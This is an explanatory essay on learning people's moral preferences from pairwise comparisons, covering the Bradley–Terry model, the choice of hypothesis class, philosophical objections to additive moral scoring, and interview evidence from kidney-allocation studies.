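# Learning Moral Preferences from Human Judgments, and the Choice of Hypothesis Class

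## What does it mean to learn someone's moral preferences, and why does it need a hypothesis class?

Learning someone's moral preferences means building a model of what they judge to be right. Researchers show the person pairs of cases, ask which case should have priority, and fit a statistical model to the answers. The model then predicts the person's judgments on new pairs. Researchers have tried this method on kidney allocation, food donations and self-driving car crashes. AI laboratories train chatbots with a closely related method, in which people compare a system's outputs. Before fitting starts, someone has to choose the set of models the method can select from, which is called the hypothesis class. Much of what the fitted model implies about the person's morality depends on this choice.

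### Why learn moral preferences at all

Instead of learning people's moral preferences, we could write a moral theory into the program, but we would have to choose one, and philosophers have argued over the candidates for centuries. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, call the lack of a formal statement of true ethical principles arguably the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions. They propose asking many people about concrete dilemmas, learning a model of each person's answers, and combining the models' predictions by vote. The vote decides only when technical solutions and legal constraints have both failed to settle the matter. They do not offer it as a replacement for ethical principles, which designers can add later, starting with the simpler settings.

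People affected by a system's decisions also have a claim to a say in its design. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, connect this claim with trust, arguing that a tool that makes decisions about serious harm should reflect the moral judgments of those who use it or suffer from its errors. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a working example at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food to pantries and similar organisations, where donors, recipients, volunteer drivers and staff answered the comparisons. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) proposed feeding surveyed preferences into the matching algorithm for kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. It also suggested that later surveys might give special standing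 to doctors, policy-makers and participants in the exchange.

Neither reason shows that the people are right. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that respondents may know little about a dilemma or spend too little time on it, and a critic can fairly object that a survey does not settle an ethical question. The best reply is that a programmer who writes an ethical theory into the system also imposes somebody's judgment, with less consultation. But the programmer still makes moral choices when the system learns from people, and some of those choices move into the design of the model, where they are harder to see.

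### One comparison, worked through

A moral preference is a person's judgment about which of two or more options one ought to choose, where the choice may harm others. Someone choosing between two patients is supposed to be impartial, unlike someone choosing a flat to suit their own tastes. Researchers usually elicit moral preferences through pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two cases and chooses one.

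Keswani and colleagues reproduce such a question from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), a study in which lay participants decided which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient appears as a short list of features (recorded properties of the case). The features and values in the table below come from that question, but the weights are invented for illustration.

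| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | Weight | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours a week | 10 | 30 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Life years gained | 25 | 25 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Elderly dependents | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Years waiting | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Score | | | | 4.1 | 3.2 |

A rule that turns each case into one number like this is called a utility function, or score. A person who follows the rule prefers the case with the higher number, so here they prefer patient A, whose number is higher by 0.9.

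Despite the word "utility", nothing in the table requires utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. Keswani and colleagues note that a score can also represent someone who decides on non-utilitarian grounds, such as a patient's past misconduct. That person's score would give misconduct a negative weight. The score records the order in which a person ranks cases, but not their reasons. Using a score does require a weaker assumption, that the person's judgments fit on one scale.

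People also waver. Given the same hard pair twice, a person may answer differently, and *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) treats this variability as inherent in human judgment of moral dilemmas. A model that predicts "A, always" from a gap of 0.9 would therefore misdescribe most respondents. The standard remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised for chess in the 1920s and which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. It converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

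P(A over B) = σ(u(A) − u(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here u is the score and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are equal. Given these two patients, someone with these weights would choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.9)), or about 0.71.

The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 10 points to every patient's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The data can therefore identify the scores only up to an additive constant (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). The odds also multiply along a chain, a property that *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces to a 1955 derivation. If the person prefers A to B with probability 0.71, and B to a third patient C with the same probability, then the gap between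 A and C is 1.8 and the model must give A a probability of 0.86 against C. This conveniently predicts the choice between A and C without anyone having to ask about it, but it assumes that the person's judgments follow the same multiplication rule.

The Thurstone–Mosteller model replaces the logistic curve with Φ, the cumulative curve of the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, as if normally distributed noise disturbed each score before the person compared them. P(A over B) is then Φ(u(A) − u(B)), or about 0.82 for a gap of 0.9. The two curves have different natural scales, but Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar once the weights adjust to real data.

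### From answers back to weights

To learn someone's moral preferences, the researcher starts with their answers and infers the weights, rather than predicting answers from known weights as we have so far. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the weights under which those answers would have been most probable.

Suppose the person chose A over B and then compared two patients with the same work hours and waiting time. C would gain 10 life years and has two dependents, D would gain 20 and has none, and the person chose D. Under the weights in the table, the first choice has probability 0.71 and the second 0.60, so the pair has probability 0.43. An alternative set of weights gives all four features a weight of 0.1. Patient B's longer working week then puts B ahead by 1.3 points, so the choice of A has a probability of only 0.21. The choice of D has probability 0.69, which gives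 the pair a probability of 0.15, so the weights in the table fit these two answers better.

A computer makes the same calculation for the whole questionnaire and searches over all possible weights. It adds logarithms instead of multiplying many small numbers, and maximises

L(w) = Σ log σ(w · (x − z))

where w is the list of weights, x lists the features of the chosen case, z those of the rejected case, and the sum runs over all the answers. The lecture slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* point out that this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between features. Noothigattu and colleagues use the same expression with Φ in place of σ and show that it is concave. A search that keeps climbing therefore cannot get stuck on a lesser hill, which is why they could fit a separate model to each of 1.3 million respondents. Chatbot training keeps the formula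 and changes the score. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, a neural network reads a prompt and a response and returns the number.

Each answer is informative only about the features on which the two cases differ. Patients A and B would both gain 25 years, so the choice between them reveals nothing about the weight of life years. Multiplying all four weights by five leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, but it raises the gap between A and B to 4.5 and the probability of choosing A to 0.99. Large fitted weights can therefore mean that a respondent answers consistently rather than that they care more. If a respondent's answers always follow a linear rule, larger weights always fit better, so the software has to add a penalty to keep the weights finite.

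### The class of permitted rules

All of this assumed that the score is a weighted sum. The search compared sets of weights and never considered, say, a rule that ignores work hours unless the patient has waited ten years. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) describe the general procedure, which is to fix a hypothesis class and then search it for the model with the smallest loss on the person's answers. The search cannot find a rule outside the class, whatever the answers are. The classes that researchers use most can be ordered roughly from narrow to wide.

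| Class | How the score arises | A rule it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A fixed weight times each feature, then a sum | Each dependent adds 0.3, the third as much as the first |
| Additive | A separate curve or step for each feature, then a sum | The first dependent adds 1, any others add nothing |
| Additive with interactions | The same, plus terms that join features | Dependents count double when the patient is young |
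| Decision tree | A sequence of if-then questions that ends in a number | Over ten years waiting: 5 points. Otherwise, any dependents: 3. Otherwise: 1 |
| Neural network | Layers of weighted sums passed through simple curves | A close approximation to any of the above, if the network is large enough |

Each of the first three classes contains the one before it. An additive model no longer requires each feature's effect to be a straight line, but it keeps the features separate. Under the axioms of Cousins and colleagues, this means that the separate effects of two changes to a patient are enough to work out their combined effect. Models with interactions drop that requirement. Trees fit less neatly into the order. A shallow tree can represent a threshold exactly but can only approximate a steady slope with steps, so trees are a wider class only when they have many branches. Neural networks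 are at the wide end even when they are small by current standards. The two-layer transformer in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), kept small so that it could be inspected, has 104,000 adjustable numbers, compared with four in the kidney table.

### Why a learner cannot do without one

A learner that permits every possible rule and treats them all alike cannot use a person's answers to predict their judgments about new pairs. A reduced version of the kidney problem shows why. Let each of the four features take only two values, low and high. There are then 16 possible patients and 120 pairs of different patients. A complete moral view of these patients is, at minimum, a table with one answer for each pair, and there are 2^120 such tables, a number with 37 digits. If a perfectly consistent person answers 60 of the questions, 2^60 tables, more than a billion billion,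 still fit every answer. For any pair the person has not yet seen, exactly half of the remaining tables favour one patient and half the other, so the learner can only guess, even after 119 answers.

If we assume that the answers come from a strict ranking of the 16 patients, only about 2 × 10^13 possibilities exist, and the learner can infer some answers from others. For example, if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Fewer than fifty well-chosen questions are then enough to settle all 120 pairs. If we also assume that the ranking comes from a linear score, only 5,376 possibilities are left. The whole gain comes from excluding possibilities in advance, since the answers themselves are no more informative than before. If a person's view is not among the 5,376, the learner will still assign them one of those rankings.

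Computer scientists call such an assumption an inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as any reason for preferring one generalisation to another, other than agreement with the examples. The coin-tossing result is a small instance of the "no free lunch" theorems, under which, roughly, no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) traces the idea back to David Hume's doubts about inferring the future from the past.

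*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that these theorems may not restrict machine learning in practice, because real problems are not a random draw from all conceivable ones. If the patterns in the world are mostly simple, a general preference for simple explanations is enough to learn them. This is a good point, and it surely applies in part to morality, since nobody's view of kidney patients is a random table of 120 answers. But a preference for simplicity is itself an inductive bias, and the textbook section *7.6 Limitations* observes that which hypothesis is simplest depends on the language used to state it. "Has any dependents" is a single question in a decision tree, while a straight line drawn through the number of dependents cannot express it. Preferring simple hypotheses therefore requires choosing a language, which is close to choosing the hypothesis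 class. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* objects that standard theory requires such a choice but gives no guidance on it, leaving it to human designers. Moral psychology currently gives them little help because, as Keswani and colleagues note, the field has no agreed account of how people reach moral judgments.

### Two kinds of error

A fitted model can go wrong for two quite different reasons. Write err(h) for the share of new comparisons on which a rule h mispredicts the person. Then

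err(fitted model) − err(person's own rule) = [err(best in class) − err(person's own rule)] + [err(fitted model) − err(best in class)]

The bracket that compares the best model in the class with the person's own rule is the approximation error. It comes from the choice of class, so more data does not lower it. The bracket that compares the fitted model with the best in the class is the estimation error, which comes from asking too few questions to find that best model. The remaining term, err(person's own rule), is above zero whenever the person's answers to the same question vary.

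Simulations can isolate each source of error because the true rule is known. Noothigattu and colleagues simulated 20 voters who scored options with linear functions of ten features, then fitted linear models to their noisy answers. The hypothesis class therefore contained the true rules, and nearly all the error came from estimation. They checked how often the learned weights led to the same group decision, among five options, as the true weights. Agreement rose from 84.3 per cent of test cases with 30 comparisons per voter to 92.4 per cent with 100. Keswani and colleagues instead simulated people who followed small decision trees, and fitted linear models to their answers. The learner could do no better than the best linear model, which still made a fair number of mistakes.

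Widening the class lowers the approximation error or leaves it unchanged, but it usually raises the estimation error, because more rules fit the same answers. A linear model of the Moral Machine data, a collection of online judgments about whom a self-driving car should spare, has 23 weights. Allowing every pair of features to interact adds 253 more. The average respondent answered about 14 questions. With so few answers per person, a narrow class that is slightly wrong may well predict better than a wide one that contains the true rule, and this is a sensible reason to choose the narrow class.

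This trade-off is common to all of machine learning, but it is unusually severe here because data is limited. A firm that wants to recognise cats can buy another million photographs, whereas data on one person's moral views has to come from that person, who will tire of answering questions. Researchers can learn more from each answer by picking the most informative questions (active learning), or they can use a wide class and penalise complicated models within it. The penalty still leaves them with a similar choice, because somebody has to decide what counts as complicated.

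### What someone settles before the first answer arrives

Before a respondent sees the first pair of patients, the designers have already decided which features to record, what noise to assume, and what form the score may take.

Designers choose the features first, and that choice limits what any model can learn. If the questionnaire omits that a patient once donated a kidney to a sibling, no model can give that fact any weight, however broad its hypothesis class. Designers can also include too many features. Noothigattu and colleagues call the features of the Moral Machine data possibly contentious on both counts, because they include gender and profession, which many people think should have no bearing on who lives, and omit probabilities and degrees of harm, which plainly matter.

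In the noise model, the choice between the logistic and the Gaussian curve makes little practical difference. Their shared assumption that a person's hesitation depends only on the gap between two scores matters more. It implies that choosing between two nearly identical patients is as hard as choosing between two very different ones whenever the gap is equal, though the second choice might well feel far harder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists this among the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, together with transitive preferences, a single underlying number and independence between answers, and says that they often fail in practice. Fang and colleagues quantify how restrictive the model is. A full description of choices among n cases needs n(n − 1)/2 separate probabilities, while the Bradley–Terry model uses only n − 1 numbers. For the 16 patients, that means 15 numbers instead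 of 120, even before any assumption about how features determine the score.

Keswani and colleagues describe the assumption that the score is linear as quite prevalent in the literature on eliciting preferences. Noothigattu and colleagues say they adopted it because it was a simple way to illustrate their framework and made the fitting easy enough to repeat for more than a million people. Both are reasons of convenience, and they leave open whether anyone judges that way.

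## What does a linear model assume about morality, and do people's judgments fit it?

A linear model makes four assumptions about how a person judges. First, each feature has a constant weight, so the step from four to five years of waiting counts as much as the step from 14 to 15. Second, the weights do not depend on other features, so a dependent adds the same number of points whatever else is true of the patient. Third, enough of one feature can make up for any loss in another. In the kidney example, where a dependent adds 0.3 points and a weekly work hour adds 0.02, thirty extra work hours a week offset two elderly dependents. Fourth, the questionnaire recorded every relevant feature, which all the wider classes also assume.

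An additive model lets a feature's weight vary with its value, but each feature still contributes independently of the others. It can also limit how much one feature compensates for another. If waiting time stopped adding points after ten years, for example, no wait could make up for a large enough loss elsewhere.

### Kagan's argument against adding

The independence assumption has a long history in moral philosophy. G. E. Moore warned in 1903 that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts, a warning that Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, illustrates with tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish. The objection that bears most directly on linear scores comes from Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*. Shelly Kagan's target was a common form of argument, whose standard example James Rachels published in 1975. Smith drowns his young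 cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Rachels's argument then runs as follows:

- The two cases are exactly alike, except that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
- Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's.
- If a factor matters morally, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ in that factor alone.
- Therefore killing is, in itself, no worse than letting die.

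Kagan rejects the premise about every pair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he argues that it presupposes the "Additive Assumption", that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its features. His main objection is that in another pair of cases, also alike except that one is a killing, the killing could seem far worse. For instance, a driver hurrying to the airport passes a man bleeding at the roadside because stopping would make him miss his flight. Another driver finds a man lying across a single-track road and drives over him for the same reason. Neither wants anyone dead. If Rachels's pair shows that killing is no worse in itself, this pair shows by the same reasoning that it is worse. The two conclusions cannot both be true, so the form of inference must be invalid.

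The same contradiction appears if we score the badness of an act as k + r, where k depends only on whether the agent killed or let die, and r depends on everything else. The two acts in each pair have the same r, so any difference in badness must come from k. To fit Rachels's pair, the two values of k must be equal, but to fit the drivers, they must differ. Making k a nonlinear function of the feature does not help, because the feature has only two values and a linear function can already assign any score to each.

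Defenders of adding can dispute what these pairs of cases seem to show. According to the encyclopedia, Scott Hill objects that Rachels's cases differ in a second way, since Jones could either kill or let die while Smith had no option of merely letting die. Frances Kamm doubts that the two men are morally equivalent. She holds that if killing one of them would bring the child back, we could permissibly kill Smith but not Jones. Warren Quinn thinks the distinction between killing and letting die concerns how much it takes to justify an act, so the two could be equally bad when unjustified, even though killing is harder to justify.

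These are good replies if the question is whether killing really is worse. They matter less to someone fitting a model, who has to represent a respondent's judgments whether or not they are correct. If a respondent finds Smith and Jones equally bad and the second driver worse than the first, no additive score over those features can reproduce both judgments.

Kagan also asks why moral factors should add rather than, say, multiply. This objection is weaker against additive models when they only have to rank options, because taking logarithms turns products into sums without changing the order. Suppose someone ranks patients by the years of life gained multiplied by the number of people who benefit. An additive model that sums the logarithms of the two factors gives the same ranking, though a linear model does not. This method fails if a factor can be zero or negative, because one feature can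 then cancel or reverse the effect of another.

### Features that change sides

Jonathan Dancy argues that such reversals can occur throughout ethics. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he writes that moral judgment does not depend on a supply of moral principles. He bases this position on what he calls the holism of reasons, the doctrine that a feature that counts in favour of one act may count for nothing in another case, or count against. That an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but for someone protesting against an intrusive law it may be a reason to go ahead. Wiping someone's brow is considerate, but we have no reason to wipe a torturer's brow when he sweats.

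Brown gives an example taken from Graham Oddie and inspired by Kant. It is better that a virtuous person is happy than unhappy, and better that a vicious person is unhappy than happy. A linear model can't fit both judgments, because the first requires a positive weight on happiness and the second a negative one. Adding an interaction term solves this, for example one that adds a point for happiness if the person is virtuous and subtracts one if not. A decision tree can also fit both judgments by splitting on virtue first.

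The table shows which hypothesis classes can represent each pattern.

| Pattern of judgment | Linear | Additive | Additive with interactions | Large trees and neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority is life years times people helped | No | Yes | Yes | Closely |
| Killing is worse in one matched pair, equal in another | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Happiness is good with virtue, bad with vice | No | No | Yes | Yes |
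| A fact missing from the list reverses a feature | No | No | No | No |

Dancy's view has most force in the last row. He does not think that anyone could list in advance all the conditions under which a promise gives a reason to act. Lechler, discussing particularists' reasons for action, reports that Selim Berker attributes two theses to particularists: holism and noncombinatorialism, which concerns how reasons combine into a verdict once we know the strength of each. Berker's example of a non-additive formula adds the strengths of two reasons, but subtracts 500 from the total when the first has a strength of exactly 10. This would be an odd moral rule, but a decision tree can represent it with one extra question. However, no class with a fixed list of features and a limited size could contain a rule that has no finite statement.

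Particularism is still compatible with learning from cases. Dancy accepts that a judge can learn from earlier cases what to look out for in a new one. He objects only to inferring that a feature must matter in a new case because it mattered in an earlier one. A statistical learner does not need that inference, because it can use earlier answers as evidence for predictions that may sometimes be wrong.

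### Redescribing the features

A standard defense of additivity against all these examples is to change the list of features. If promises made under duress do not count, we can replace "promised" with "promised freely", and if promises to do something immoral do not count either, we can exclude those too. Dancy replies that the reason is still just the promise, and that the absence of duress only enables it to be one. This distinction hardly matters for prediction, because "promised freely" predicts a verdict equally well whether or not it is itself a reason. It would matter if the model also had to state the person's reasons.

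Brown presses the defence further and finds that it succeeds too easily. He first considers a naive version of additivity, on which the value of "X and Y" is always the value of X plus the value of Y. If Y is X itself, then the value of X must be twice the value of X, which is possible only if it is zero. The naive rule therefore makes everything worthless, because it counts whatever X and Y share twice. His corrected version is

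v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(if X, then Y)

where "if X, then Y" means only that X is false or Y is true. The value of a person's being virtuous and happy is then the value of their being virtuous, plus the value of their being happy if virtuous. This is consistent with the Kantian view, but the second term already refers to virtue. The dependence between the features has moved into the description of one of them.

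This flexibility makes preferences harder to learn. In the reduced kidney problem with 16 possible patients, a linear score in the original four features allowed only 5,376 rankings. If we add a new feature for every pair, triple and quadruple of those four, the score is still a weighted sum, but its 15 weights can produce every possible ranking, roughly 2 × 10^13 of them. Assuming that the score is additive then rules out only circular preferences, and a person's answers reveal far less about pairs of patients they have not seen. Brown reaches the same conclusion about value in general, arguing that additivity, properly defined, places almost no constraint on how we rank complete possibilities.

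A more disciplined defence restricts the features to things that matter in themselves. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, argues that the goodness of a thing is always the sum of the goodness of its features, starting from the assumption that there are ultimate bearers of value, such as freedom from pain. A respondent who counts dependents only when they are young then need not be a counterexample. The respondent may care about children growing up without a parent, and the number of dependents is a poor measure of that. If the questionnaire recorded the right quantity, its weight might be constant. This defence is more promising because it could turn out to be false. But the designers would have to know what people ultimately care about before writing the questionnaire, and the questionnaire was largely meant to find that out.

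### How twenty people chose between patients

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public, recruited online, between January and July 2024. The participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was writing rules for kidney allocation. They said which patient features should count, then chose between two patients in each of three pairs, explaining their choices aloud. Each patient was described by six features: life years gained, dependents, obesity, weekly work hours, years waiting and past serious crimes. The researchers built the first pair for each participant so that two features the participant had called relevant favored different patients. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers to them.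 Participants split 14 to 6 on one of these and 12 to 8 on the other.

Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or otherwise treated features non-linearly. Three considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One of them explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two lose a parent. Four gave weight to waiting time mainly between five and ten years, after the interviewers told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. An additive model can represent both patterns, with a step in the curve for dependents and a bend in the curve for waiting time.

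Other patterns violated independence. Two participants said that child dependents matter only when the children are young, or when the patient is young enough for that to be likely. Another put more weight on waiting time in the third comparison than in the second, because the patients in the third were closer on dependents and life years. Some participants treated obesity as a medical risk or a sign of irresponsibility, but others wanted caution where genetics or poverty might have caused it. The patient profiles did not record the cause, so this is a small example of the last row of the table.

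Participants also simplified the problem before solving it. Seven ignored small differences even in features they considered relevant, which the researchers call pruning. One participant ignored a two-year difference in waiting time and decided by life years. When the choice remained hard, eight used a single prominent feature to decide, though not all the same one. In the third comparison, patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years, while patient B had none and would gain 20. One participant went by life years and chose B. A second chose A because ten more years could mean leaving behind a young adult rather than a child. A third thought the considerations cancelled out and chose A for having waited longer.

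Pruning causes trouble even for very flexible models, because it depends on comparing two patients and not on scoring each of them. One participant looked first at life years, and at dependents only if the life years were close. Suppose that "close" means within four years, and consider three patients:

| Patient | Life years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 0 |
| Y | 16 | 1 |
| Z | 12 | 2 |

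Y beats X on dependents, since their life years are close, and Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z on life years, which differ by eight. A model that gives each patient a single score cannot reproduce this cycle, whether the score comes from a weighted sum or a neural network. Someone who saw the three choices side by side might well revise the rule, but a survey that shows one pair at a time does not prompt them to.

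Some of the evidence favours linear models. Four participants resolved hard choices by giving each patient points, and one added that dependents and life years should weigh more than the rest. When the interviewers described five strategies, most participants rated building if-then rules and adding up weighted features as closest to their own. Many chose the weights as the best match, although they could say which features mattered more but not give numbers.

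Twenty interviews can show that a way of reasoning exists, and perhaps that it is not rare, but these counts say little about how common it is among the public. The two shared pairs were unusually hard, which may have encouraged shortcuts that people would not need in ordinary cases. Participants' explanations may also differ from how they actually decided. Keswani and colleagues note that participants often confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as policy. Still, much of what participants said is hard to reconcile with a linear model.

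### Good deeds and bad deeds

Psychologists have tested the assumption about compensation more directly, by asking how good and bad acts combine in the judgment of one person. In experiments that Dwight Riskey and Michael Birnbaum published in 1974, participants judged how commendable or reprehensible someone would be if they had carried out a given set of actions. The worst deed dominated the judgment, and good deeds made up for it only in part. Birnbaum had found in 1972 that the judgment of someone who had committed two wrongs was pulled towards the worse one, and depended on the difference in severity between them as well as their average severity. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarise this work in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* as background to their own study, which found departures from simple addition in ten language models.

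Suppose a theft scores −5 and each hour of volunteering scores +1. In a linear model, a thief who volunteers for six hours comes out better than someone who did neither. If good deeds compensate only partly, perhaps no number of hours would be enough. An additive model could represent this with a curve for volunteering that levels off below five points. A later study that Zhang and colleagues cite gives some support for this, since a larger good act offset little more than a smaller one. An additive model has more difficulty if the worst act affects how people judge everything else, because the effect of a good deed then depends on the other acts it is judged with.

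Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence that averaging describes how people evaluate character from several traits. Averaging is easy to test against adding. If someone has done one act worth +3, a further act worth +1 raises the total to 4 but lowers the average to 2. Fitting a model to people described by one act each would not show which rule is right.

All of these were judgments of a person's character. Someone choosing between kidney patients may combine features differently, particularly if they think past conduct should not count.

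### Why a wrong model can still predict well

The best defence of linear models is that they often predict well even though people do not think linearly. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, drew on a large body of research comparing linear formulas with the intuition of clinicians and other experts. Formulas with fitted weights were better than the experts at predicting numerical outcomes, such as a graduate student's grades, from numerical information. Dawes showed that "improper" models, whose weights were not fitted to the outcome, also beat expert intuition, and that giving every feature the same weight worked quite well.

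Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's example of a formula that predicts marital happiness by comparing how often a couple has sex with how often they argue. In a colleague's data, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, while 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued. The formula therefore classified 40 of the 42 couples correctly, although it clearly does not describe how a marriage works. Cook (2013), in *Robustness of equal weights*, quotes Daniel Kahneman's conclusion that equal weights are likely to predict new cases about as accurately as a regression that was optimal for the original data.

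Part of the explanation is that many comparisons are easy. If a person cares about two features that vary independently, both favour the same patient in half of all random pairs, and any linear model whose weights have the right signs will predict the answer. With three features this happens in a quarter of pairs, and with six in only one pair in 32. The pruning in the interviews may help the linear model, since fewer features remain to conflict. The interviewees also decided quickly when every feature they cared about favoured the same patient.

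Reversals reduce a linear model's accuracy more, by an amount that depends on how often they occur. In the example of virtue and happiness, suppose 90 per cent of the people described are virtuous. For pairs of people who differ only in happiness, a linear model with a positive weight on happiness predicts 90 per cent of the judgments correctly. If only half the people are virtuous, no weight on happiness does better than chance.

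A linear model's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people make moral judgments by adding. Zhang and colleagues, following Birnbaum, also argue that a sum gives a fairly good fit to any rule under which every act affects the judgment, so researchers can tell such rules apart only by choosing cases where the rules predict different judgments. This also means a linear model can do well overall and still fail on the hard trade-offs where a hospital would most want help.

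Dawes's evidence applies only partly to moral preferences. A student's later grades provide an independent test of both the formula and the expert, but no later record shows who ought to have received a kidney. The model can be checked only against the person's own judgments, so the finding that formulas beat experts has no direct counterpart. The robustness of linear models may carry over, in that rough weights can reproduce many of the answers a more complicated rule would give.

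Whether accurate prediction is enough depends partly on what people want from such a system. In the kidney interviews, 13 of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful, for example in filtering patient profiles or applying rules set by experts. One liked the idea that a computer could do "the cold math" and spare them the guilt. But 17 urged caution, citing errors, bias against marginalised groups and the loss of empathy, and several wanted a human to make the final decision. One participant worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process" and might therefore rank priorities differently. A linear model with excellent predictions would not fully address that worry. If it ranked a patient with three dependents ahead, its explanation would include the second and third dependents, even if the person it was fitted to had cared only whether the patient had any.

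## What goes wrong when a person's moral rule lies outside the class?

Some of the interviewees in the kidney study cared whether a patient had dependents, but not how many. Suppose one of them gives a patient 2 points for having any dependents and 0.2 points for each life year gained. No linear model can express this rule, but a linear learner will still return the linear model that comes closest to the person's answers.

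### The closest straight line

Least squares is a simple way to define "closest". It picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. The table shows the line it fits to the person's points for 0 to 3 dependents, weighting each number of dependents equally.

| Dependents | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's points | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fitted line | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Error | +0.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

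The slope is 0.6, so the fitted score adds 0.6 points per dependent. The intercept, also 0.6, cancels out when we compare two patients. Even with exactly the right weight on life years, this score reverses both of the following judgments.

| Comparison | Person's scores | Linear scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dependent, 20 years against 3 dependents, 17 years | 6.0 against 5.4 | 4.6 against 5.2 |
| 1 dependent, 17 years against no dependents, 25 years | 5.4 against 5.0 | 4.0 against 5.0 |

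A different slope would not solve the problem. A linear score gets the first comparison right only if two extra dependents count for less than three life years, or under a year and a half each. It gets the second right only if one dependent counts for more than eight life years. No linear score that counts life years in a patient's favour can meet both conditions. A real learner would have only the person's choices, not their points, and would fit a logistic curve instead of using least squares, but it would have the same problem.

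Collecting more answers does not help either. Suppose patients gain anywhere from 5 to 25 years, with every value equally likely, and 0, 1, 2 and 3 dependents are equally common. The linear score above predicts about 89 per cent of this person's judgments on random pairs, and no other weight on dependents does noticeably better, so the remaining 11 per cent is approximation error.

Unlike random slips, these mistakes are spread unevenly, so an error rate of 11 per cent may be less tolerable than it sounds. The line's largest error is to underrate patients with exactly one dependent, by 0.8 points. As a result, those patients lose to patients with three dependents, and to patients with none, in cases where the person would have chosen the patient with one.

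### How the questionnaire changes the answer

The slope of 0.6 came from a questionnaire in which 0, 1, 2 and 3 dependents were equally common. If the researchers had described different patients to the same person, they would have found a different slope.

| Dependents in the questionnaire, equally common | Fitted slope | Life years one dependent is worth | First comparison | Second comparison |
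|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 2.0 | 10 | Reversed | Correct |
| 0 to 3 | 0.6 | 3 | Reversed | Reversed |
| 0 to 5 | 0.29 | 1.4 | Correct | Reversed |
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 | Correct | Reversed |

Although this person has followed one rule throughout, a researcher with the first questionnaire would report that the person cares a great deal about dependents, and a researcher with the last would report that the person does not care at all. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) states the general principle that the quantity a regression estimates depends on the distribution of the cases when the model is wrong but not when it is right.

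*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) describes a second effect, which could mislead anyone comparing respondents. When the true relationship is curved and the cases are a random sample, the fitted slope varies from sample to sample even if the answers contain no noise. Two people with the same moral rule could therefore receive different weights only because the software drew different patients for them. The usual standard errors can miss this variation. In a regression on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, the usual standard error for one measure of industrial land use was just over half the standard error obtained without assuming that the model was correct.

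For pairwise comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, say exactly what "closest" means. They study Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without building a separate reward model. The scores that DPO can learn are limited to those that the language model can express, so the language model itself supplies the hypothesis class. With unlimited data, fitting picks the score r in the class that minimises

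Σ n(x, z) · KL( p(x, z) ‖ p_r(x, z) )

where n(x, z) is the number of times the pair comes up, p is the true probability that people choose x over z, and p_r is the probability that the score r implies. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second probability is from the first and is zero only when they agree. If some score in the class makes every term zero, the counts n do not matter. Otherwise, they determine which pairs the fit sacrifices. Nothing in this result is peculiar to language models, since maximum likelihood has the same property for any class of scores.

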